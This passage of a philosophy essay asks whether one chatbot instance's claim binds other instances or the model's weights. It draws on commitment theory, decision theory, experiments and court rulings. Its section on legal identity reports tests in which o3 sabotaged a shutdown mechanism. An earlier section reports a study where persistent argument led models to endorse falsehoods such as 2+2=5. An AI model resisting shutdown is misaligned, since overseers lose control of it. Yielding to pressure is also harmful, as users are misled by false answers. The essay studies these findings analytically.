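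Ana can rely on A's claim within Monday's conversation. If she asks A which other manuscripts come from the same decade, A will start from 1611, and she can plan her catalogue accordingly. C might start from 1613. Even if A's claim also bound C, Ana could not plan around that until she had told C the date. C would then probably go along with 1611, but it would do so because she had told it.

Geurts still leaves room for shared commitments. He holds that people can be committed without suspecting it, because a commitment is a social relation and not a state of mind, so C's ignorance is no obstacle. Harris thinks this is a serious weakness in the theory. Speakers take on commitments because of the effect on what they and others will do, and he cannot see how a commitment could have that effect if nobody knew about it. He imagines that one person has asserted something to another, and that both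 now share the delusion that it was the opposite. Geurts's theory seems to leave the original commitment in place, but that commitment will not influence either of them.

Neither person in Harris's example knows about the commitment. B and Ben have likewise never heard of the 1611 date, so committing B to it would serve no purpose. But when Ana talks to C, she knows what A said, will rely on the date, and can bring it up. Harris's objection is therefore strong against the idea that A's claim binds every instance, but weaker against the idea that it binds the instances Ana talks to.

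Geurts adds a principle that limits the spread of commitments further. Nobody can be committed to another person, he argues, unless that person accepts that they are. In his notation, C*xy*(*p*) means that *x* is committed to *y* to the truth of *p*, and the principle reads:

If C*xy*(*p*), then C*yx*(C*xy*(*p*)).

If Fred tells Wilma that he will mow the lawn and she answers that he must be joking, he has not given her a commitment that she can hold him to. Ben has not accepted the 1611 date, since nobody has mentioned it to him. If a commitment requires this kind of acceptance, neither B nor the weights can have a commitment to Ben about that date.

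Ana accepted a commitment, but it is less clear whose. Geurts remarks that readers of an anonymous pamphlet may know its author only as "whoever wrote this", and Ana similarly knows her source as whatever told her 1611. She may also believe that she talks to the same Claude every day. That would explain why she complains to C, but it cannot make C the right party. Barney would not have to mow Wilma's lawn just because she mistook him for Fred.

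### Copies that choose together

In the counterfactual test, we imagine A giving a different answer while C stays the same. Some decision theorists would say this is the wrong thing to imagine when A and C are copies.

The idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who discussed it in the 1980s using the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gives a player more points whatever the other does. Hofstadter argued that two players who know they are equally rational should cooperate anyway, because the same reasoning will lead them to the same choice, and 3 points each is better than 1. He called this superrationality.

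Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later built a related idea into functional decision theory. They argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of the procedure it follows, and choose the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure is running. Two copies of a program run the same procedure, so each in effect chooses for both, although no signal passes between them. On this view, if A had answered 1613, the procedure's output would have been different, so C would have answered differently too.

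This is right when the copies receive the same input and process it in the same way. If Ana and Ben type exactly the same words, and the company fixes the seed and controls the rounding, A and B must give the same date. It is also roughly right for questions of policy that come up in many conversations. When an instance decides whether to invent a date or admit that it doesn't know, thousands of other instances face much the same choice, and most will probably make it the same way. The instance should therefore weigh the harm of thousands of invented dates instead of one, which is a reason for care that a human archivist hardly ever has.

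This reasoning is weaker when the inputs differ. The same procedure can give 1611 for Ana's photograph and 1613 for Ben's description of the binding, just as one doctor can prescribe different drugs to two patients. A's answer is then only weak evidence about B's, and random sampling makes it weaker still.

Hofstadter's game shows how much this matters. If the other player's choice matches yours with probability *r*, cooperating is worth 3*r* points on average, and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better only if *r* is more than 5/7, about 71%. Two sessions that each say 1611 with probability 0.6 will match only 52% of the time. Even this overstates the connection, since the draws are separate and one session's date doesn't affect the other's.

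Even perfect correlation would not be a commitment. People need commitments because a speaker might otherwise go on to say something else. If B is certain to say 1611 whenever A does, Ana gains nothing from B being obliged to stand by the date. The decision theory does not imply that B owes anyone an explanation. Superrational players have not promised each other anything, which is why their cooperation is surprising.

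### How firmly the weights hold a claim in place

If instances really did choose together, their answers would have to stay the same across very different conversations. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested something close to this by trying to argue models out of claims that almost nobody doubts. They were looking for core beliefs, which are convictions so central that people keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them.

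The researchers chose five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. In each dialogue the model first rejected the statement, and the researchers then pressed it for up to 20 turns without offering any evidence about the statement itself. They told the model that it was only repeating its training data and could not check any of it, asked it to trust them as a friend, quoted its earlier concessions back at it, and described its habits of argument as ways of avoiding the issue. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They ran each combination of model and statement five times, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 0, for a total of 400 dialogues.

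Every model gave way on at least one path, either endorsing the false statement or openly suspending judgement. The 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough for all eight. Some of the 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals. They gave way later, after conceding that their confidence merely reflected their training and then being told that this left them no grounds for rejecting any particular claim.

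The study does not show how often this happens, because Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in any one of the five runs, and they report no rates. They give two accounts of the procedure, one in which each dialogue continued for all 20 turns and another in which they stopped as soon as the model gave way. They did not test people with the same script. Some of the models may have been playing along, although the researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers and told the models not to merely entertain the claim. The results do not cover models released since February, and Anthropic has described training a later one, Opus 4.7, on data meant to make it less likely to yield to users.

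Even so, the set-up separates what the weights contribute from what a conversation contributes. Each fresh dialogue began with a rejection of the false statement, however an earlier one had ended. The weights therefore gave every instance the same starting position, and a fairly firm one. But a conversation could move an instance away from it, in some cases even on simple arithmetic. Where the weights favoured one answer and concessions in the conversation favoured another, these models gave up the answer and kept the concessions. Ana's manuscript date almost certainly has less support in the weights than 2 + 2 = 4, so there is less to stop two conversations from ending up with different dates. (Sokol and colleagues did not test less central claims, so they cannot say how much easier those would be to dislodge.)

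Speakers aren't always at fault for backing down. Discursive responsibility requires people to defend a claim or withdraw it, and Sokol and colleagues found that the models defended their claims while they had a rebuttal and withdrew them when they ran out of rebuttals. They conclude that for current models it is "argument all the way down". A person who withdrew "the Earth is round" because a stranger had pointed out that all knowledge comes from somewhere would be taking the duty to give reasons too far. But each instance was at least answering for claims it had made in the same conversation.

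### A conversation forked at turn five

Conversations can also be copied partway through, and then two instances share much more than their weights. Suppose A told Ana in turn three that the manuscript dates from 1611, and in turn five that a notary wrote it. She then continues the conversation from there in two windows. Shanahan and Singler note that a stalled conversation can restart later, so the company only has to store the text twice. In the left window, the chatbot then says that the paper came from Venice, and in the right window it says Genoa.

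The counterfactual test supports the rule that branches share only the claims made before the split. If A had said 1613 in turn three, both windows would contain 1613, and both continuations would be likely to build on it. If Genoa had appeared in the left window, the right window would not have changed. The date and the notary therefore bind both branches, while Venice binds only the left and Genoa only the right. If Ana persuades the left branch to withdraw its claim about the notary, the right branch still has to defend or withdraw that claim.

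Philosophers have long debated a human version of this case, which they call fission. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that both people wake up with his character and seem to remember his life. He can't be both, since they are two people, and choosing one would be arbitrary, since each has an equally good claim. Parfit concludes that he is neither, but that his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. If the same is true of Ana's chatbot, neither branch is strictly the speaker of turn three, but both take on what that speaker owed. Similarly, when a company splits in two, the law can make both successors answer for its old debts.

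David Lewis (1976) wanted to keep the ordinary idea that a person who survives is identical with someone who exists later. He treated a person as a series of stages joined by the right kind of mental continuity. If a person is going to divide, there are two persons all along who share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. On this view, two speakers told Ana 1611 in turn three, using one set of words. Each branch is then answerable for a claim it made itself, rather than one it inherited.

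On Lewis's account, if Ana opens a hundred windows on Tuesday, a hundred speakers told her 1611 on Monday, but if she opens none, only one did. This is odd but tolerable when it comes to giving reasons, because each branch can explain the date without preventing the others from doing so. Blame needs more care, because if the date is wrong, Ana received only one false claim, and whoever tracks the chatbot's reliability should count one error, however many windows she opened. Parfit's account avoids multiplying the speakers, but it needs an explanation of why a successor should answer for the words of someone it is not. Under both accounts, the same claims bind the same branches, so Ana can use the rule without choosing between them.

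Ana could continue the right window with a different model and still point to the 1611 date on the screen, but she would have nothing to point to in an empty window with the original weights. Knowing about a claim and honouring it depend on the copied text, which the weights can't replace.

### Linking one instance's memory to another's

*Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) tested what happens when one copy of a model can read another's internal state directly, as B cannot read A's. Xu ran 600 trials with each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each trial, two copies of the same model read private cards about choosing a delivery service. For example, one card said to choose by speed and the other by reliability, and only the first mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. The copy with the second card then answered questions while reading its partner's stored keys and values alongside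 its own.

When Xu gave the two memories equal weight, the receiving copy stated its partner's surcharge every time. But when Xu asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, Qwen gave its partner's in 49.3% of answers and Llama in 49.1%. Neither ever made this mistake without the link. These rates are what one would expect if the copy ignored whose priority was whose, although the partner's card named its owner. When Xu gave the partner's memory double weight, the rates rose to 95.8% and 85.1%. In one example, a Qwen copy had chosen a delivery plan for its reliability. Once linked, it wrote that it had chosen a different plan for its speed, and gave its partner's code word as its own.

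The stored keys also record the position of each token, and in this set-up the two memories occupied the same positions. Some systems instead place the borrowed memory in front of the receiver's own. When Xu did this, Qwen's errors fell to 5.0%, but Llama's fell only to 43.4%. Neither model got better at saying which priority was its partner's. After the move, correct answers to that question fell from 17.3% to 12.8% for Qwen and from 41.0% to 31.5% for Llama. The models also could not tell that something foreign was present. With double weight and overlapping positions, Qwen reported an inserted memory in 96.1% of answers when Xu linked its partner's memory and in 93.9% when he linked a copy of its own.

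So B could read A's memory and know that the manuscript dates from 1611 without knowing who had said so. It might tell Ben that it had given him that date itself. By contrast, the colleague who overheard the archivist remembered both the claim and who made it. People sometimes forget who said something, too. Xu cites a 1989 study in which members of a group took turns naming examples of a category, and some later recalled their partners' examples as their own.

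A defender of the model view could deny that the linked copies made a mistake, because if both copies are one speaker, the partner's priority was that speaker's priority too. But the copies had different assignments, and the reasons for keeping them apart are obvious when the copies work for different people. Xu imagines an assistant that negotiates for one user, reads the memory of the assistant on the other side, and could start pursuing the other user's priorities while reporting them as its own user's. If Ana and Ben were negotiating the price of the manuscript through two instances of the same model, each would need an instance that did not take on what the other person's instance had agreed to.

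A short written message worked better than the link. When the partner wrote a few words about its decision and signed them with its name, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own, and both usually said correctly whose it was. Without the signature, Qwen claimed the partner's priority in 14.6% of answers, and Llama still never did. The experiment covers two small models and one kind of invented task, so the exact figures may not carry over to the systems that Ana and Ben use. Xu advises people who build such systems to keep a record outside the model of where a shared memory came from.

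## Challenging, retracting and punishing a claim at the level of the weights

Ana can return to Monday's conversation and ask A how it knows that the manuscript dates from 1611. A may point to the inscription in her photograph, or it may look again, find that it misread a numeral, and say it can't date the manuscript after all. Either reply meets the duty to give reasons or withdraw the claim about as well as a human archivist could.

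The withdrawal becomes part of that one conversation's text, and Ana's catalogue still contains the date until she changes it. Chatbots also tend to apologise as if the correction applied beyond the conversation. In an invented exchange in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a voice assistant gives the wrong time for a film and then says, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." A could keep such a promise only while Ana stayed in the same conversation.

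A rule could treat a claim withdrawn by one instance as withdrawn by every instance of the same weights. The dialogues that Sokol and colleagues ran are a good reason to avoid such a rule, because every model in them eventually gave way on some plain truth. Under the rule, one user could get an instance to withdraw "the Earth is round" on behalf of the model while other instances were teaching it in thousands of conversations.

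The rule could cover only well-founded withdrawals, but then someone has to decide which ones are well founded. An instance can't do this for the others, since it sees only its own conversation. Newspapers have the same problem with readers' complaints, and an editor decides which ones deserve a printed correction. A company that runs a chatbot can employ someone to do the same, and then it has several ways to make the correction.

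### What would withdraw the claim everywhere

The most direct way is to edit the weights. Put simply, a layer that retrieves a fact, such as Michael Jordan's sport, takes a vector *k*, which represents the subject, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. The product *Wk* carries the fact. Suppose an engineer wants the layer to return a different vector *v* for the same subject. The smallest change to the matrix that does this is

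*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. For any other vector *m*, the layer's output changes by (*v* − *Wk*) times the overlap *k*ᵀ*m* / *k*ᵀ*k*. If Ben words his question so that the overlap is 0.3, the output changes by only 30% of the full correction, and he may still get the old answer. If the vector for a different manuscript has an overlap of 0.9, the output for that manuscript changes by 90% of a correction that was not meant for it.

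Practical editing methods choose *k* more cleverly and limit the spread, but researchers keep finding faults of this sort in them. An edited model often gives the new fact when asked for it directly, then answers a related question as if nothing had changed. Long series of edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Most of these tests used open models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so error rates in the larger models may differ.

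Ana's date raises a more basic difficulty. A read it off a photograph, and the weights probably never contained a fact about this manuscript that could be corrected. An engineer could add one, but that would not be a retraction. A speaker can withdraw "1611" by no longer vouching for it, without offering another date, whereas the formula requires some *v* to replace it.

To retrain a model, the developer trains it further on examples that include the correction, which shifts a great many weights slightly. The new answer is more likely to survive a change of wording than an edited one, but training takes time and can alter other answers in ways the developer didn't intend. Both editing and retraining replace the set of weights that produced the claim. On the strictest version of the model view, then, the weights that gave Ana the answer 1611 never retract it, even though the new weights don't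 repeat it.

Someone who thinks a model survives retraining can say that the model has changed its mind, but a change of mind alone does not retract a claim. An archivist who privately stops believing that the date is 1611 has not withdrawn it until she tells Ana.

The third way is for the company to add a sentence to the system prompt, which is included in every new conversation in its product, and leave the weights unchanged. The German beauty company Aesthetify did something similar in April 2025, after the chatbot on its website had wrongly called its two managing directors medical specialists. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that took the company to court, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and then had it reworked. The reworked version had a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt"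 (medical specialist) and a filter that suppressed the word in its replies. The parties agreed that the chatbot could no longer make the false statements.

The filter left the model unchanged, so an instance could still generate the false title, but the software would stop it before a visitor read it. The filter was also crude. Aesthetify's website had at some point advertised that some of its doctors really were specialists, and the filter would presumably block that claim too.

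| Measure | The weights | What Ana hears if she asks again | What she hears if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one fact | replaced | probably a new answer, with no mention of the old one | nothing |
| Retrain | replaced | the same | nothing |
| Correct the system prompt | unchanged | that 1611 was a mistake, if the prompt mentions it | nothing |
| Filter the replies | unchanged | an answer without the date | nothing |
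| Write to everyone who was told 1611 | unchanged | whatever the instance says | that 1611 was a mistake |

Only the last row contains what people would ordinarily call a retraction, because it reaches the person who was told. When car makers recall a faulty model, they fix the design for new cars and also write to the owners of old ones. A company with user accounts and stored conversations could find Ana in the same way, but it would need those records because the weights contain no list of the people who have chatted with the model.

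On the model view, a correction in the system prompt also has the wrong scope. It doesn't reach a hobbyist who runs a downloaded copy of the same weights. If the company replaces the model but keeps the prompt, the correction applies to weights that never made the claim.

### Where a punishment could land

Butlin and Viebahn require an asserter to be open to sanction because they see assertion as a social practice governed by norms. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they divide this requirement into three demands. Hearers must keep track of how credible the asserter is, the asserter must be sensitive to their judgement, and losing credibility must be bad for the asserter. They considered Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow and concluded that neither chatbot meets the third demand. People can judge a chatbot less credible and send it feedback, but a system with no interests of its own can't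 be worse off for it.

Even if they are wrong about interests, neither an instance nor a name meets both of the other two demands, lasting reputation and sensitivity to rebuke, when many instances run on one set of weights. Ana can keep track of A's credibility during a conversation, but the lasting reputation belongs to a name such as Claude or ChatGPT, which covers every instance and usually several versions of the model, and which can't respond to a rebuke. If Ana writes "You misread the inscription, and I nearly printed it", the rebuke enters A's text and may make A more careful in everything it writes to her afterwards, but it has no effect on B or on the weights. The company that owns the name has a lasting reputation and can respond to rebukes, and it can also lose customers.

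Ana could instead press the thumbs-down button. If the company uses these ratings for training, it adjusts the weights so that replies like the one she disliked become less likely in the next version. One way Schlangen considers of making chatbots more like persons is to give the model a name and let it suffer when people stop using it or developers retrain it. He grants that this gives "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate".

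Suppose 40% of sessions about some document give the wrong date, many users complain, and after retraining only 10% do. The users have improved the chatbot. But Ana's complaint had the same effect as a complaint about any other session with the same error, and the change came after her conversation with A was over. It applied to every later instance, including those that would have given the right date anyway. Similarly, when car insurance premiums rise for everybody in a town with many accidents, the town's drivers may become more careful, but a pedestrian whom one of them has injured would not feel that anyone had answered for the injury.

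A defender of the model view might reply that an aggregate sanction suits weights. If the weights are the speaker, a penalty ought to reach all their instances, and how often a model gets dates wrong is a fair basis for one. People should indeed trust a model less when it errs often. But a record of errors gives Ana no one to question about her own date, and even things that make no claims, such as thermometers, can have a bad record.

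Schlangen also considers ways to make challenges less necessary. A chatbot could name a source for everything it says, which would pass the duty to justify on to the source, but he points out that the attribution is as unreliable as the claim. His more useful suggestion is to rely on chatbots where their claims can be tested quickly. If Ana can enlarge the photograph and read the inscription herself, it matters much less who would have been responsible for the claim of 1611.

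### When nobody seems to be answerable

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when people would normally look for someone to blame and no one fits. Their usual examples are self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, because the makers of these learning systems cannot fully predict or control what they do. Löhr argues that chatbots create a different kind of gap, which he calls a speech act responsibility gap, because a speaker is responsible to the hearer in particular for the truth of a claim.

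Many philosophers would hold the company or the engineers responsible and treat the chatbot as their proxy. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He then imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that spends a year adapting to its owner. It says the sun is shining when it isn't, or leaves dinner cold in the oven. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device still has to learn. Amazon can't explain the errors because the learning has made the device's workings opaque. Löhr concludes that Alexa is the proper target of the owner's complaint. In his view, people must either widen their notion of responsibility to include such machines or accept that the machines do not speak and that nobody has words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

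Löhr's argument works less well for Ana's chatbot than for Alexa 2.0. The weights don't learn from her while she talks, so the company can't excuse a wrong date by saying that the model is still getting to know her. Not knowing why something went wrong is a poor excuse anyway. A restaurant owner who has no idea why the cook put sugar in the soup still owes the customer an apology. Löhr could fairly answer that the customer may also want an explanation from the cook, which the owner's apology doesn't replace.

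But Alexa 2.0 is in one house and has one history, so "the chatbot itself" refers to a single thing people can complain to. Ana's chatbot is talking to thousands of people at once. Even if everyone agreed to widen responsibility, they would still have to decide whether to hold A, the conversation or the weights responsible, and Löhr's example doesn't help with that.

### Tying acts to people and to agents

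Lawyers face the same difficulty when AI systems act as well as speak. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, divide it into two problems. Thin identity means tying each act of an AI system to a human principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts. They compare this to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Thick identity means identifying the AI agents themselves as lasting units with stable and coherent goals.

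Their example is set in 2030. A man lets his phone's assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult one company's model and send out a cluster of cheap models from another company. Three months later, two FBI agents visit him because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the AI agent that authorised the connection.

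Thin identity would lead investigators to the people behind these systems, but Arbel and colleagues think the law will need more. In their example, if a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Wal-Mart, the employee, who could most easily have prevented the killings, would have had no legal reason to do so. They think capable AI agents already pursue goals their owners don't fully know, so a penalty has to reach the agent that chose the act.

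Arbel and colleagues don't rely on the weights to decide what to punish, even though everyone can say exactly which weights a company uses. They argue that a penalty works only if it frustrates the goals that led to the act. In their example, one of two identical twins is punished whenever either misbehaves. If the twins don't care about each other, punishing her has no effect on the other twin when the other is guilty. If each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one is useless even when she is guilty, so the law has to punish both.

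In the case of the two dates, this makes the question partly empirical. Penalising B for what A told Ana won't change how either behaves if B's only goal is to help Ben, but a penalty on the chatbot as a whole could influence every instance if they all share the goal of keeping people's trust in it.

There is a little evidence on whether models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The tests are from 2025, and a change of wording can affect a model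 for other reasons, so the results only weakly support treating all instances as one agent. They also don't show that the models care what happens to copies working on other people's tasks.

The weights are also sometimes too narrow a unit. Agents built on several companies' models may pursue one plan together, and a single agent may receive new weights halfway through a long project while keeping its instructions and memory. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. They warn that this promise won't have the intended effect if the agent with the goals is a conversation or a group.

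Their solution is a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans own it and are named in a public register, and AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. When the owner sets it up, one AI manager receives a secret digital key for issuing tokens with limited powers. In their example, one instance's token lets it inspect network settings but not change them, and another's lets it spend up to $100. A bank that receives a request checks whether the token covers it. The bank doesn't have to know whether two instances are the same agent, because the law treats anything done with a valid token as an act of the A-corp.

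This establishes thin identity, since every token can be traced to an owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from financial incentives. AI agents need computing power to achieve anything, and a court can take an A-corp's assets, so they argue that an AI manager will share control only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps that share control with the wrong systems will lose their assets and disappear, and the remaining ones will behave like agents with consistent goals, whichever models they use.

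Suppose Ana's chatbot belonged to an A-corp that signed each of its replies. She could present the signed message giving the date 1611 and demand that the A-corp answer for it, even if it had since switched models. If Ben used the same A-corp, it would also have to answer to him for the date 1613. If his chatbot ran on identical weights under another A-corp, that A-corp would owe Ana nothing. A signature identifies who must answer for a claim, as people hope shared weights will, and it can also distinguish between the A-corps serving two users whose interests conflict.

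No evidence yet shows that such firms would organise themselves as the proposal predicts, and the proposal mostly concerns acts such as payments and contracts. An act legally counts as an A-corp's only if a valid certificate accompanies it, so firms would have a motive to leave ordinary conversation unsigned. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss making A-corps compulsory. Even then, a signature would show Ana who had authorised the reply but not why it gave the date as 1611.

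### What courts have done

Courts have so far dealt with chatbots' claims without creating new legal persons. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It told him that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. When he applied, the airline refused. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update would have helped later customers, but not Moffatt, who had already paid.

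Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports damages of $650.88. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot gave him untrue or misleading information through the airline's negligence, and he lost money by relying on it. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

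The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Two of its channels had contradicted each other, much as A and B did, and it asked the tribunal to hold the customer to the version he hadn't relied on. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which part of the site to trust. It could reach that result without asking what kind of thing the chatbot was. In a post to a mailing list for lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) warned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

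The Higher Regional Court of Hamm went into more detail on 12 May 2026, in the case against Aesthetify. On 3 April 2025 a visitor to the company's website had asked its chatbot three questions about the two directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. Neither had trained as a specialist, and the last two specialist titles don't exist. The text that the company said it had used to train the chatbot contained no false statements about them.

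Aesthetify argued that these answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and nobody could establish whether the errors came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture of these. The court considered this irrelevant. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the chatbot was merely a technical tool the company used to communicate with potential patients. Aesthetify had decided to use it and could limit what it said. The court took the ease of the April repair as evidence of that control.

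The court in Hamm relied on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. No human decides what goes into each contract, yet the firm offering the software is responsible for it. The court acknowledged that this software drew on human-written passages, which the chatbot may not have done, but held that the difference didn't affect the result.

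Aesthetify had corrected its chatbot and admitted the error but refused to sign a promise, backed by a penalty, that the statements would not recur. Under German competition law, signing such a promise removes the presumed risk of repetition, which stopping the practice usually doesn't. The court therefore banned each of the three descriptions and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for every culpable breach, or up to six months' detention for the directors if the company can't pay. Schlangen remarks that making a chatbot a legal person would still lead back to some natural person in the end, and that no chief executive seems willing to accept this.

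DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable, but the judgment is against their company. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment in June as not final, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper knew of no comparable decision in the United States, but points to a 2025 California law, AB 316, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault was theirs.

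The ban shows what a commitment for every instance might look like. It covers whatever Aesthetify tells consumers about its directors in the course of business, so it would apply in every new conversation, and would still apply if Aesthetify switched to a different language model or used a leaflet. It would not apply to another clinic using the same weights.

If an auction house had run the chatbot that Ana and Ben used, the house would be responsible to Ana for what she was told and to Ben for what he was told, and nobody would have to settle whether A and B were one speaker. This would be true even if the claims contradicted each other. An airline that promises two passengers different refunds can pay both. A manuscript can't date from both 1611 and 1613, but an auction house can compensate each buyer who lost money by relying on a wrong date.

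Ana's case is less favourable. Both rulings concern companies whose chatbots talked about the companies' own services, whereas Ana used a general-purpose chatbot whose operator wasn't selling her anything connected with the manuscript. A claim like Moffatt's also requires a loss, and so far she has only entered a date in a catalogue. Neither ruling entitled anyone to an explanation. Moffatt received money, and the consumer association received a ban and €260 for its warning letter. A court that followed these rulings could make a company pay for a wrong date without anyone telling Ana why the chatbot chose 1611.
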